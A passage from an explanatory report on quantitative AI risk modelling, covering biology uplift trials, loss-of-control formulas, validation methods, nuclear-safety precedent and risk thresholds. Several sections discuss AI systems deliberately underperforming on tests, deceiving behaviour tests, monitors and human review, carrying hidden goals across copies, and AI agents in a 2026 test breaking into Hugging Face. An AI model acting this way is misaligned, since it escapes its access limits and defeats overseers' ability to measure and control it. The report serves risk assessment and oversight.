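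Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement with Righetti is some reassurance about the arithmetic and the choice of inputs, but they were responding to his model and had no more past epidemics to learn from than he did.

### How long an attacker would keep trying

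Laboratory success also depends on persistence. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed experts and superforecasters. Righetti uses answers from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about how long people who already intend such an attack would keep working on it. The typical forecast was that 35% would continue for at least three months, 15% for six months, 5% for a year and 1% for two years. Estimates based on past terrorist plots are higher, at between 37% and 64% for six months, but many of those were bomb plots, which need different skills.

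Under these conditional forecasts, if AI cut a year's work to six months, the share of attackers who persisted long enough would rise from 5% to 15%, even if AI did not improve their chance of success at the end. A success rate can miss this effect, so a trial should record how quickly people progress as well as how many finish.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that represent stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The AI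 group could use the leading systems of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Success rates were so low that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

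Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction in success of about a quarter and a more than 2.5-fold increase, but the estimated probability that AI helped is 86%.

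### What the trial settles in the risk model

The trial provides evidence about laboratory success, one of the six quantities that Righetti's model multiplies together. Increasing laboratory success by a factor of 1.42 in every group would therefore raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.21%. The ends of the trial's interval would give 0.11% and 0.39%. This calculation applies a result for novices to PhDs as well, and assumes that AI does not affect planning, persistence or the number of attempts.

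The gains on the three core tasks don't simply multiply, because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI. Applying the 1.42 to each task would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9, but the same statistical model estimates an uplift of only 1.32 times for the whole core sequence.

The trial also suggests that the AI systems of mid-2025 had not reached Righetti's laboratory threshold, since an improvement of ten percentage points lies outside the approximate interval. However, the trial only partly matches Righetti's test, which allows three months instead of eight weeks and requires one continuous procedure rather than separate, partly simplified tasks. The trial also did not test whether AI would help people obtain materials or set up a laboratory, because participants did not have to do either.

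Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images could have helped the systems diagnose problems. More practice might have produced better results, but people within the AI group who used the systems more did no better at cell culture. The AI systems tested are also now more than a year old.

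In a commentary for METR (2026), Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He also values the success rate without AI, which experts had disputed. But he stresses that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat, that AI could enable novices to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder to run.

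Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. They greatly overestimated both, while cell culture was easier than the researchers had expected. These errors should reduce confidence in expert estimates of laboratory success, but they don't refute Righetti's estimate of what would happen if AI raised success by ten percentage points. The trial tested whether AI had raised it by that much.

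### Why computer tests give a larger figure

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month, found a much bigger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The exception was a test with long written answers, on which the two groups scored about the same.

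An analyst who treated the rise from 5% to 17% as an improvement in laboratory success would multiply the risk by 3.4 and get a 0.5% yearly chance of an epidemic, more than twice the figure based on the laboratory trial. The computer study measures whether people can get correct information from AI, while the laboratory trial measures whether they can also act on it. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text does. A detailed risk model should therefore have separate steps for knowing what to do and doing it. Computer tests could then inform the first step, even when a new AI system appears before anyone can run another trial.

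Such trials are slow compared with the pace of releases. Righetti reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. He suggests running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. He limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, at least in part, because a developer cannot withdraw a freely downloadable model if a later trial finds a problem with it.

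### Replacing the baseline in loss-of-control models

Without AI, the chance that an AI system escapes its operators' control is zero. Dividing the risk with AI by this baseline is meaningless, and subtracting the baseline gives the total risk. An analyst can instead compare a new AI system with an earlier one, or the same system with and without a safeguard. These comparisons show whether the risk is rising, but the analyst still needs to estimate its size.

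Murray and colleagues believe their method would work for loss of control because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. However, they have tested the method only on cyberattacks, and the actor in loss of control is unusual. Criminal groups each have their own motives and resources, but a developer can run thousands of copies of one AI system, all with the same flaws, so counting each copy as a separate attacker would be misleading.

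A more suitable formula starts with the situations in which an AI system could do serious damage:

harm per year = opportunities × P(harmful attempt) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt) × harm per failure

| Factor | What the analyst estimates | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | How often the system has enough access and ability to cause serious harm | Records of its tools and permissions, and capability tests | It may gain access that nobody intended to give it |
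| Tendency | How often it would attempt a harmful action that nobody authorised | Behaviour in tests and in internal use | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Failure of safeguards | How often isolation, monitoring and human review would all fail | Exercises that simulate an attempt | One weakness may defeat several safeguards |
| Consequence | How much harm would follow before people regained control | Analysis of the systems it could reach | No catastrophic cases exist to learn from |

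Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's AI agents have 10,000 opportunities a year to do something harmful and attempt it in one out of every 10,000, or once a year. If the safeguards stop 95% of attempts, one gets through every 20 years on average. With ten times as many opportunities, one would get through every two years on average, even if the agents' behaviour and the safeguards stayed the same. The analyst therefore has to estimate the agents' tendency to attempt harm separately from the number of opportunities they have.

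The formula suits a sudden loss of control, in which somebody could identify an AI system's harmful attempt, but not Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, which may involve no such attempt. For the gradual pathway, an analyst would have to model how quickly people come to depend on AI and whether they could still reverse that dependence.

### When copies and safeguards fail together

An average tendency of one in 10,000 can describe two different dangers. Each agent might have a small, independent chance of doing something harmful on each occasion. Or there might be a one in 10,000 chance that the AI system has a hidden goal that leads every copy to act whenever it can. In the invented example, both cases average one attempt a year and 0.05 attempts that get past the safeguards. In the independent case, the developer has about a 5% chance each year of at least one failure, usually a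 single one. In the shared case, the chance is only 0.01%, but about 500 attempts succeed together. The developer could learn from isolated failures, but might not get the chance to do so after 500 at once.

Safeguards can also share a cause of failure. Suppose a developer relies on tests of the AI system's behaviour, automated monitoring and human review, and each misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the system can deceive all three. The chance that they all miss it then rises to 5.1%, about 50 times as high. Improving the monitor would hardly change that figure unless the improvement also made the monitor harder to deceive.

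Murray and colleagues also note that their results assume tests reveal an AI system's full ability. Testers may not try hard enough, or the system may deliberately underperform, and either would cause every risk model that uses those tests to underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to outweigh every other input once a risk model includes it. In loss of control, deliberate underperformance could be part of the threat itself, and it would also make the evidence about the hidden ability less reliable.

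Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide their mistakes, and that experts disagree about which steps belong in the path to harm and how likely each step is. An analyst should therefore build more than one version of a loss-of-control model, because wide ranges on a single version would hide that disagreement.

### How a developer can argue that the risk is low

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a developer can argue that the total risk is small by showing that just one factor is close to zero. For less capable systems, the easiest argument was that they lacked the ability to cause serious harm. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4.6 showed that this argument is becoming less reliable.

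As that argument weakens, developers have to rely more on evidence about tendency and safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports are broad enough to address all four factors. To judge such a report's argument, a reader also needs to know whether the evidence for one factor depends on another. For example, finding little harmful behaviour in internal use is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected most of it.

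Outsiders can do little to check this, because records of internal use and descriptions of monitoring are often private and, according to one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic's risk assessment lacks an independent audit. An auditor could test the monitoring by inserting simulated harmful actions into the records and counting how many the developer finds. If the developer found 90 out of 100, it could not reasonably treat a lack of alarms as proof that nobody had attempted a harmful action.

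### What the 2026 break-in shows

A precursor event completes only part of the path to a catastrophe. One example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in an OpenAI test, which provides evidence about opportunity, tendency and the failure of safeguards.

This event also exposes a step that many risk models leave out. It began in a test, so a risk model that starts when a developer releases an AI system to the public would not include it. Tests of dangerous abilities can create unusually good opportunities for harm, since developers may give agents powerful tools and difficult goals. The analyst should therefore count testing and internal use as opportunities for harm and estimate how often their isolation fails.

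The agents in a single test also share an environment, so one gap in its isolation could let many of them escape. Chin distinguishes harm caused by one AI agent from harm that arises through interactions between several agents and can't be traced to any one. An analyst who studied each agent alone could miss a plan that needs several of them, or a mistake that one passes on to the rest.

A precursor event can greatly change the estimate for a step. Suppose an analyst considers two theories equally likely before the break-in. Under one, the yearly chance that agents reach an outside system without permission is 1%, and under the other it is 50%. After the break-in, the probability of the first theory falls from 50% to about 2%. The analyst should then treat unauthorised access as a realistic possibility, even without knowing exactly how often it will happen.

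The same event provides very little evidence about the rate of catastrophe. Suppose a year has three incidents, none of them catastrophic. The expected rate of catastrophe is 3% a year if one such incident in 100 would lead to catastrophe, but 0.003% if the proportion is one in 100,000. Three incidents are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. Even if they were independent and otherwise similar, they would rule out only proportions above about 63%, with 95% confidence.

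The count of incidents is uncertain too, because outsiders learn only about those that somebody detects and discloses. To estimate a rate, they also need to know how many times agents had a similar opportunity and did nothing wrong. Both numbers change as developers release new AI systems and fix the weaknesses that earlier incidents revealed, so last year's rate may not apply to this year's systems.

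Developers could make these events more useful by publishing how many opportunities agents had and how many attempts safeguards blocked. If agents made 203 unauthorised attempts in a million comparable tasks and safeguards stopped 200, the observed attempt rate would be about one in 5,000 and the safeguards' observed failure rate about 1.5%. An analyst could use both figures in the formula, allowing for undetected attempts, but would still need separate evidence about what an agent could do after getting past the safeguards.

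## Checking whether a risk model can be trusted

Analysts usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with events. Insurers, for example, can test a model of flood damage against flood records. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and the model is meant to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop did not resolve this problem. Analysts can still test parts of a model and work out which errors in the rest would change a decision.

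### Backtesting on smaller harms

To backtest a model, an analyst runs it for a past period and compares the result with what happened. Models of catastrophic cyberattacks can be partly tested against ordinary attacks, which happen every day and would probably involve some of the same steps. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small companies implies 128 successful attacks a year (10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4%), which an analyst could compare with police and insurance records. SaferAI had not yet made such comparisons when it published its models.

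A close match can mislead if the records are incomplete. If police recorded 130 attacks but only one victim in four reported the crime, the true number would be about 520, four times the model's figure. Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely, especially on the size of the damage. The total can also look right because an underestimate of attempts offsets an overestimate of the success rate, so the analyst should check each factor as well as the total where the records allow.

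Backtests can also show whether the uncertainty ranges are too narrow. If an analyst gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about two of the true values should fall outside them. If eight do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since well-judged, independent ranges would produce that many misses in fewer than one in 2,000 such tests. The analyst has to write down the predictions before looking at the records, or it becomes too easy to adjust the model until it fits.

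A risk model's success at predicting ordinary losses is weak evidence that it can predict extreme ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe asteroid impacts as an exception. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits the Earth. No comparable law lets a modeller use data on a thousand phishing losses to estimate how often a power grid will fail.

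### Testing single steps

Controlled studies can test one step of a model even when nobody can test the whole model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a study's result with the model's estimate before adding the study's data to the model. Once the data have been added, agreement between the estimate and the result is no longer a test of the model.

Suppose a model includes the assumption that AI raises a novice's chance of getting into a company's network from 20% to 37%. A trial would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. With 30 in each group, the chance of detecting it falls to about 30%, so a trial that found no effect would be only weak evidence against the model.

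If a large trial contradicts the estimate, the analyst should check that both concern the same step under similar conditions. Volunteers attacking a simulated network with no defenders may do better than criminals attacking a real one, or worse because they have less to gain. If the step and conditions match, the analyst should revise the estimate and recheck the same experts' other estimates, as with the forecasters who misjudged the 2025 laboratory trial.

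A risk model can pass such a test at every step and still be wrong overall if it omits a route to harm or treats linked steps as independent.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when an input changes. In this invented example, an analyst expects AI to cause 1,000 extra attempts at payment fraud a year and expects 4% of them to succeed. Each success costs the victim $100,000 in stolen money and $5,000 for an investigation, so the added harm is $4.2 million a year. The developer has decided to add a safeguard if the added harm exceeds $10 million a year.

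| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an investigation | $5,000 | $1,000 to $20,000 | $4.0 million to $4.8 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 2% to 12% | $2.1 million to $12.6 million |

An error in the estimated chance of success could change the decision, because the added harm passes $10 million once that chance exceeds about 9.5%. The cost of an investigation is more uncertain, with a twentyfold range compared with a sixfold range for the chance of success, but no value in that range would change the decision. The analyst should therefore stop refining the investigation cost and ask experts whether the chance of success is likely to be above or below 9.5%.

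Changing one input at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. If the number of attempts were 1,500 instead of 1,000, the added harm would be $6.3 million. If the chance of success were 8% instead of 4%, it would be $8.4 million. Neither error alone would affect the decision, but together they would bring the added harm to $12.6 million.

Jackson and colleagues warn that some models will be so unstable that the conclusion changes within the plausible range of the inputs. That result is still useful, because it shows that the model can't settle the decision without better evidence. However, sensitivity analysis can't reveal a missing step, because it only changes inputs the analyst has already included.

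### Whether the ranking holds

A risk model may reliably show which safeguard would help most even if its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. Suppose one panel of experts estimates that independent payment checks would prevent $2 million of fraud a year, payment limits $1 million and staff training $300,000. A second panel estimates $9 million, $5 million and $2 million. The estimates differ more than fourfold for every safeguard, but both panels rank the safeguards in the same order. If a third panel also ranked independent checks first but put training above payment limits, only the order of the last two would be uncertain.

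Jackson and colleagues propose a similar check, which is to see whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when the analyst switches to another set of expert estimates. They accept that a stable order shows only that the model is coherent. All the expert panels may have worked from a fault tree with the same step missing. A ranking also can't show whether the best safeguard is good enough, so a developer still needs to estimate the size of the remaining risk to judge whether it is acceptable.

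### Comparing several models

The workshop participants largely agreed that the field should expect to need several models of AI risk. One reason is that different questions call for different models. A model used to check whether a risk has passed a limit needs to be most accurate near that limit, while one used to choose between safeguards needs to trace how each safeguard reduces harm.

Comparing models can also expose their errors. If models with different structures give similar results, analysts can trust the results more, and if the results differ, the gap points to the assumptions that matter most. But the models have to be independent, because two teams that rely on the same benchmark and consult the same experts can agree closely and share the same mistake.

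Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with better records, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Jackson and colleagues mention it as a possible approach for AI, but models of catastrophe have no record of forecasts checked against outcomes, so the weights would be another judgement. A simple average can also mislead. If one model puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, which comes almost entirely from the first model. The analyst should report both figures and explain which assumption accounts for the difference.

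### When more detail makes a model worse

The workshop participants doubted the value of very detailed models partly because, when data are poor, the results can depend heavily on assumptions with little evidence behind them. Even correcting a known fault, such as a failure to account for links between steps, can add inputs too uncertain to make the correction worthwhile.

A calculation supports their concern. Suppose a model multiplies three quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. With ten such quantities, the factor is about 9. To match the three-part model's uncertainty, the experts would have to answer each of the ten narrower questions to within a factor of about 1.5.

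Experts can sometimes estimate the parts of a step more accurately than the whole, which is the main argument for splitting it. An analyst can test this by asking experts to estimate quantities whose true values only the analyst knows, once as a whole and once in parts. If estimating in parts isn't more accurate, the extra detail may still help explain the path to harm, but it shouldn't increase anyone's confidence in the total. When there was little evidence, the workshop participants preferred to combine several weak sources and aim for an estimate within the right order of magnitude.

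### A log of assumptions

Every model relies on assumptions that may stop being true. Jackson and colleagues recommend logging each assumption with the evidence for it and the analyst's confidence in it. Each entry should also include an event that would overturn the assumption, so that the analyst decides in advance what would show it to be wrong. The entries below are examples.

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would overturn it |
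|---|---|---|---|
| Banks recall 40% of fraudulent payments in time | Bank records | High | The recorded share falls below 30% |
| AI raises the number of fraud groups by half | Experts, who disagreed widely | Low | Police find far more first-time offenders than this implies |
| Better scores on Cybench mean more help for attackers | Expert judgement | Low | The best AI systems solve every task |
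| AI agents can't reach outside networks during tests | Checks of the test environment | Medium | An agent reaches one |

The last two events have already happened. Claude models solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave them, and agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. An analyst who had written these entries in 2025 would have known immediately which parts of the model to revise.

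An event that would overturn a risk model is useful as a check only if somebody would notice it. Jackson and colleagues suggest watching threat intelligence, incident databases and records of how attackers use AI systems. Outsiders can see only some of these, because the records of use belong to the developers.

Participants generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. Suitable triggers include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result and the failure of a core assumption. With only an annual review, analysts could work from an outdated model for months after a major release, or spend weeks rechecking a model when nothing had changed. A review date is still useful because gradual changes, such as companies improving their backups, may never trigger an update. Analysts should also keep the old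 versions, because unaltered past predictions are the best material for a later backtest.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Advocates of AI risk modelling often point to nuclear power, and Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study's history shows what a risk model can contribute before anyone can validate it.

The study's team set out to calculate both the probability and the consequences of serious reactor accidents. A 1957 study had estimated only an upper limit on the damage, because experts at the time did not think they could calculate the probability. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the team divided the reactor into smaller systems, estimated how often each would fail, and combined the results using fault trees and event trees. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study, it announced that a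 person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

Complaints from Congress led the NRC to appoint a review group, which spent a year on the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. They were much more critical of how the team had applied it:

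- The error ranges were "greatly understated", partly because of poor data and faulty statistics.
- The team had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards.
- The calculations were so hard to follow that other experts could not check them properly.
- The summary, which was the part most policymakers read, did not make the uncertainty clear enough.

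The reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The weak treatment of common-cause failures may have made them too low, while the team's failure to allow for operators improvising during an accident made them too high. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study against the charge of optimism, judging that its average was most likely 12 times too high and its error ranges 13 times too narrow.

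One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by operating experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by then. With 95% confidence, 300 reactor-years without a core melt rule out only rates above about 1% per reactor per year, so any claim of a much lower rate had to rest on the model.

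The NRC accepted the criticism. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, according to a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the study to compare accident sequences or designs if they took the reviewers' criticisms into account.

### What Three Mile Island showed

Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of cooling water and operator mistakes. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the NRC, points out that the study's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

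The accident was a much weaker test of the study's probabilities. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (the study's report number) found that one such accident in about 400 reactor-years was consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that size. But that record is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one accident per 16,000 reactor-years to one per 72. Three Mile Island therefore supported the team's view of which causes mattered but could hardly confirm its probabilities, a distinction the NRC had already drawn in its January statement.

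After the accident, official commissions called for more risk assessment, and regulators gradually returned to the method. The NRC later drafted a successor study of five plants and, in June 1989, formed a special committee to review its methods and conclusions. The 1975 study had not received an adequate review of this kind. Some of the old problems may have persisted. A later report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plant risk assessments assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

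The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the method's success looks inevitable in hindsight. People remember the Reactor Safety Study partly because an accident soon supported some of its findings. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online post, also questions how much the study can teach people about AI, because it was highly specialised and made a huge number of small predictions. A few of these were likely to come true by chance. This concern applies less to the study's findings on small leaks and operator error, which were among its main conclusions.

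A bigger difference is that nuclear engineers could collect failure rates for valves and pumps, and similar reactors ran for decades. AI developers replace their systems within months, and nobody can list an AI system's parts and give each a failure rate. The nuclear example therefore supports writing down the paths to harm and letting critics examine them, but it gives little reason to trust the first estimates of total risk.

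### The charge of false precision

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and no theory of technology and politics is as dependable as the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

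A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring can't detect forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

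That number is so large because very few of the events in the example are rare. If both forecasters predicted 1,000 independent events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, the second forecaster's figures would imply about ten occurrences. Almost certainly none would happen, and the exaggeration would be obvious. Researchers could run such a test on rare industrial accidents or cyberattacks, but the results wouldn't show that a forecaster's skill extends to predicting extinction.

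Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of political legitimacy. They believe a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that putting a percentage on a guess does not provide one. They limit this argument to public policy on existential risk. They accept that forecasts may help companies, and they support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects.

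### Decisions rest on estimates anyway

The main reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a $1 billion disaster in the coming year. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster exceeds 0.4%. A developer that declines is acting as though the chance is lower, even if nobody has stated a number. Stating it lets others ask what evidence supports it.

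The same reply applies in part to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their view that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk is also a judgement about an uncertain danger. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. That is sensible where such policies exist, but a developer deciding whether to release a system may have no option that is good at every level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable principle for governments but less persuasive when a company's decision exposes other people to the danger.

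The reply shows that an estimate is unavoidable, but not that anyone can make a good one. Writing down 0.3% doesn't make the estimate more accurate than the unstated belief it replaces, and readers may trust it more than they should. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantitative methods, accept that these are only as valid as their assumptions.

The objection is strongest against a single probability of extinction or loss of control, because analysts cannot use past cases or trials to tell a small chance from a tiny one. It is much weaker against a model of ransomware, which analysts can partly check. Models of an engineered epidemic fall in between.

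In 1978, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts with inadequate data to map the possible accident sequences, state the limits of their knowledge and, at most, put bounds on what they can't measure. This advice suits the untestable cases. For the $2 million safeguard, an analyst could report that the evidence is consistent with any chance from 0.01% to 5% a year, and that the safeguard is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.4%. The developer would then know that the evidence doesn't settle whether the safeguard is worth buying, which a single estimate of 0.3% would have hidden.

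## Using a risk model to set limits and decide

A developer may use a finished risk model to choose between two safeguards, judge whether a system is safe enough to release, or show a regulator that it has kept within a limit. The model must meet different requirements for each of these uses.

### What each decision needs

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that choosing between safeguards may require only a lower bound or a correct ranking of the safeguards, while enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. The table applies this distinction to five common decisions.

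| Decision | What the model has to supply | The most damaging mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard to add | The right order of benefit | Omitting a route that only one safeguard blocks |
| What to measure next | The inputs that could change the decision | Treating a guess as settled |
| Whether to refuse a release | A lower bound above the limit | Estimates that are too high |
| Whether to release a system that the developer can withdraw | An upper bound until the next review | Missing a fast route to harm |
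| Whether to publish a model's weights | An upper bound for as long as people may use them | Assuming that attackers' skills will stay the same |

A risk model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, so it can justify refusing a release but not approving one. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, listed scenarios that add up to 1 in 5,000 justify refusal, but a total of 1 in 50,000 doesn't justify approval, because the scenarios left out could bring the risk above the limit.

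To put an upper bound on risk, a modeller can look for a step that every route to catastrophe has to pass through, including routes nobody has thought of. This works because the chance that several things all happen can't exceed the chance of any one of them. Adding more scenarios never produces an upper bound, since there may always be another. Suppose a developer offers a system only to 20 vetted banks, so outsiders can misuse it only by stealing the weights or breaking into a bank's account. If the chance that either happens is at most 1 in 500 a year, and the chance that a catastrophe follows is at most 1 in 20, outsiders add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of catastrophe. The second figure is still a judgement about unlisted attacks, but it doesn't have to be precise. Harm by the banks' own staff, or by the AI system acting on its own, would need separate bounds.

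### Applying a risk threshold

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of harm, not what the AI system can do. In this invented example, a regulator allows an AI system to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and the analyst thinks the modelled scenarios hold a quarter of the total risk. Their allowance is

limit × share of the risk = 1/10,000 × 1/4 = 1/40,000

If the risk from the modelled scenarios is now 1 in 10,000, safeguards have to reduce it to a quarter of that. A developer who compared the 1 in 10,000 directly with the limit would wrongly conclude that the system had passed.

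The calculation works only if the safeguards also cut the unlisted risk fourfold. Before the developer adds them, the total risk is 4 in 10,000, of which 3 in 10,000 is unlisted. Safeguards that affect only the modelled scenarios would reduce the total to 3.25 in 10,000, more than three times the limit. Restricting who can use the system is more likely to reduce unlisted risks than filtering one kind of request, so the analyst needs to explain which safeguards produce the cut.

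The required cut also depends on the share of total risk that the modelled scenarios account for. If they account for a tenth, safeguards have to cut their risk tenfold, and if they account for half, twofold. If the modelled risk could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,500, meeting the limit at that value takes a sixteenfold cut. The regulator therefore has to specify whether the average estimate or a high percentile must meet the limit.

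A risk limit must specify whether it applies to each system or to the whole industry. Ten systems that each add an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 together add about 1 in 1,000. A regulator who wants to hold the whole industry to 1 in 10,000 would have to limit each of the ten to 1 in 100,000.

A single limit can treat harms of very different sizes alike. Touzet and colleagues describe how banks deal with a similar problem. A one-day value-at-risk of $1 million at 95% confidence means that the bank has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million that day, but it doesn't show how large the losses could be on the worst 5% of days. Banks can also calculate the average loss on those days, called conditional value-at-risk. For AI, a limit on events with more than 50 deaths would count an attack that kills 60 people the same as an epidemic that kills a million. A regulator could avoid this by setting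 several limits, with stricter limits for higher death tolls.

No calculation can determine how much risk people should have to accept. AI development mostly endangers people who do not control it, which is a reason not to let developers choose the limit alone. One alternative to a fixed limit is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle used in aviation. A company keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This requires less knowledge of the total risk, but it could permit a very dangerous system if good safeguards are expensive. Setting a fixed limit as the maximum and applying the cost test below it would avoid that problem.

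### Why aviation can use a stricter number

The usual limit for large passenger aircraft is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI system that runs all year operates for 8,760 hours, so a limit of one catastrophe per 10,000 years equals one per 88 million hours, about 11 times looser than the aviation limit. But if the developer runs 1,000 copies and counts each copy's hours, the same limit equals one catastrophe per 88 billion hours, about 88 times stricter than the aviation limit. The two limits are also hard to compare because an AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a plane crash.

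The aviation limit applies to each type of failure, so it also involves an allocation. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have one catastrophic failure in every 10 million flight hours. Engineers can support such low estimates by combining failure rates they can measure. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. AI developers have no comparable failure rates to combine, and their safeguards may not fail independently.

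### A probabilistic threshold for cyberattacks

Most developers still use capability thresholds. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that these are yes-or-no cut-offs, even though the danger rises gradually. Many of these thresholds also focus on spectacular new attacks, which could distract developers from growth in ordinary ones, and don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

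A few thresholds include numbers. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, set one at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested treating a system as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but a later version dropped this figure. Both thresholds measure how much a system helps attackers, which is only part of the path to harm.

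The January 2026 paper proposes using a Bayesian network, the diagram of linked probabilities that SaferAI also uses, to estimate the chance that a system crosses a threshold. The analyst would work as follows:

1. Describe the threshold in words. In the paper's example, an AI system crosses it by changing attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or by shifting the threat rapidly or dramatically.
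2. Divide it into parts, such as finding flaws, stealing passwords and deceiving people.
3. Turn each part into variables with a few possible states, and draw arrows from causes to effects.
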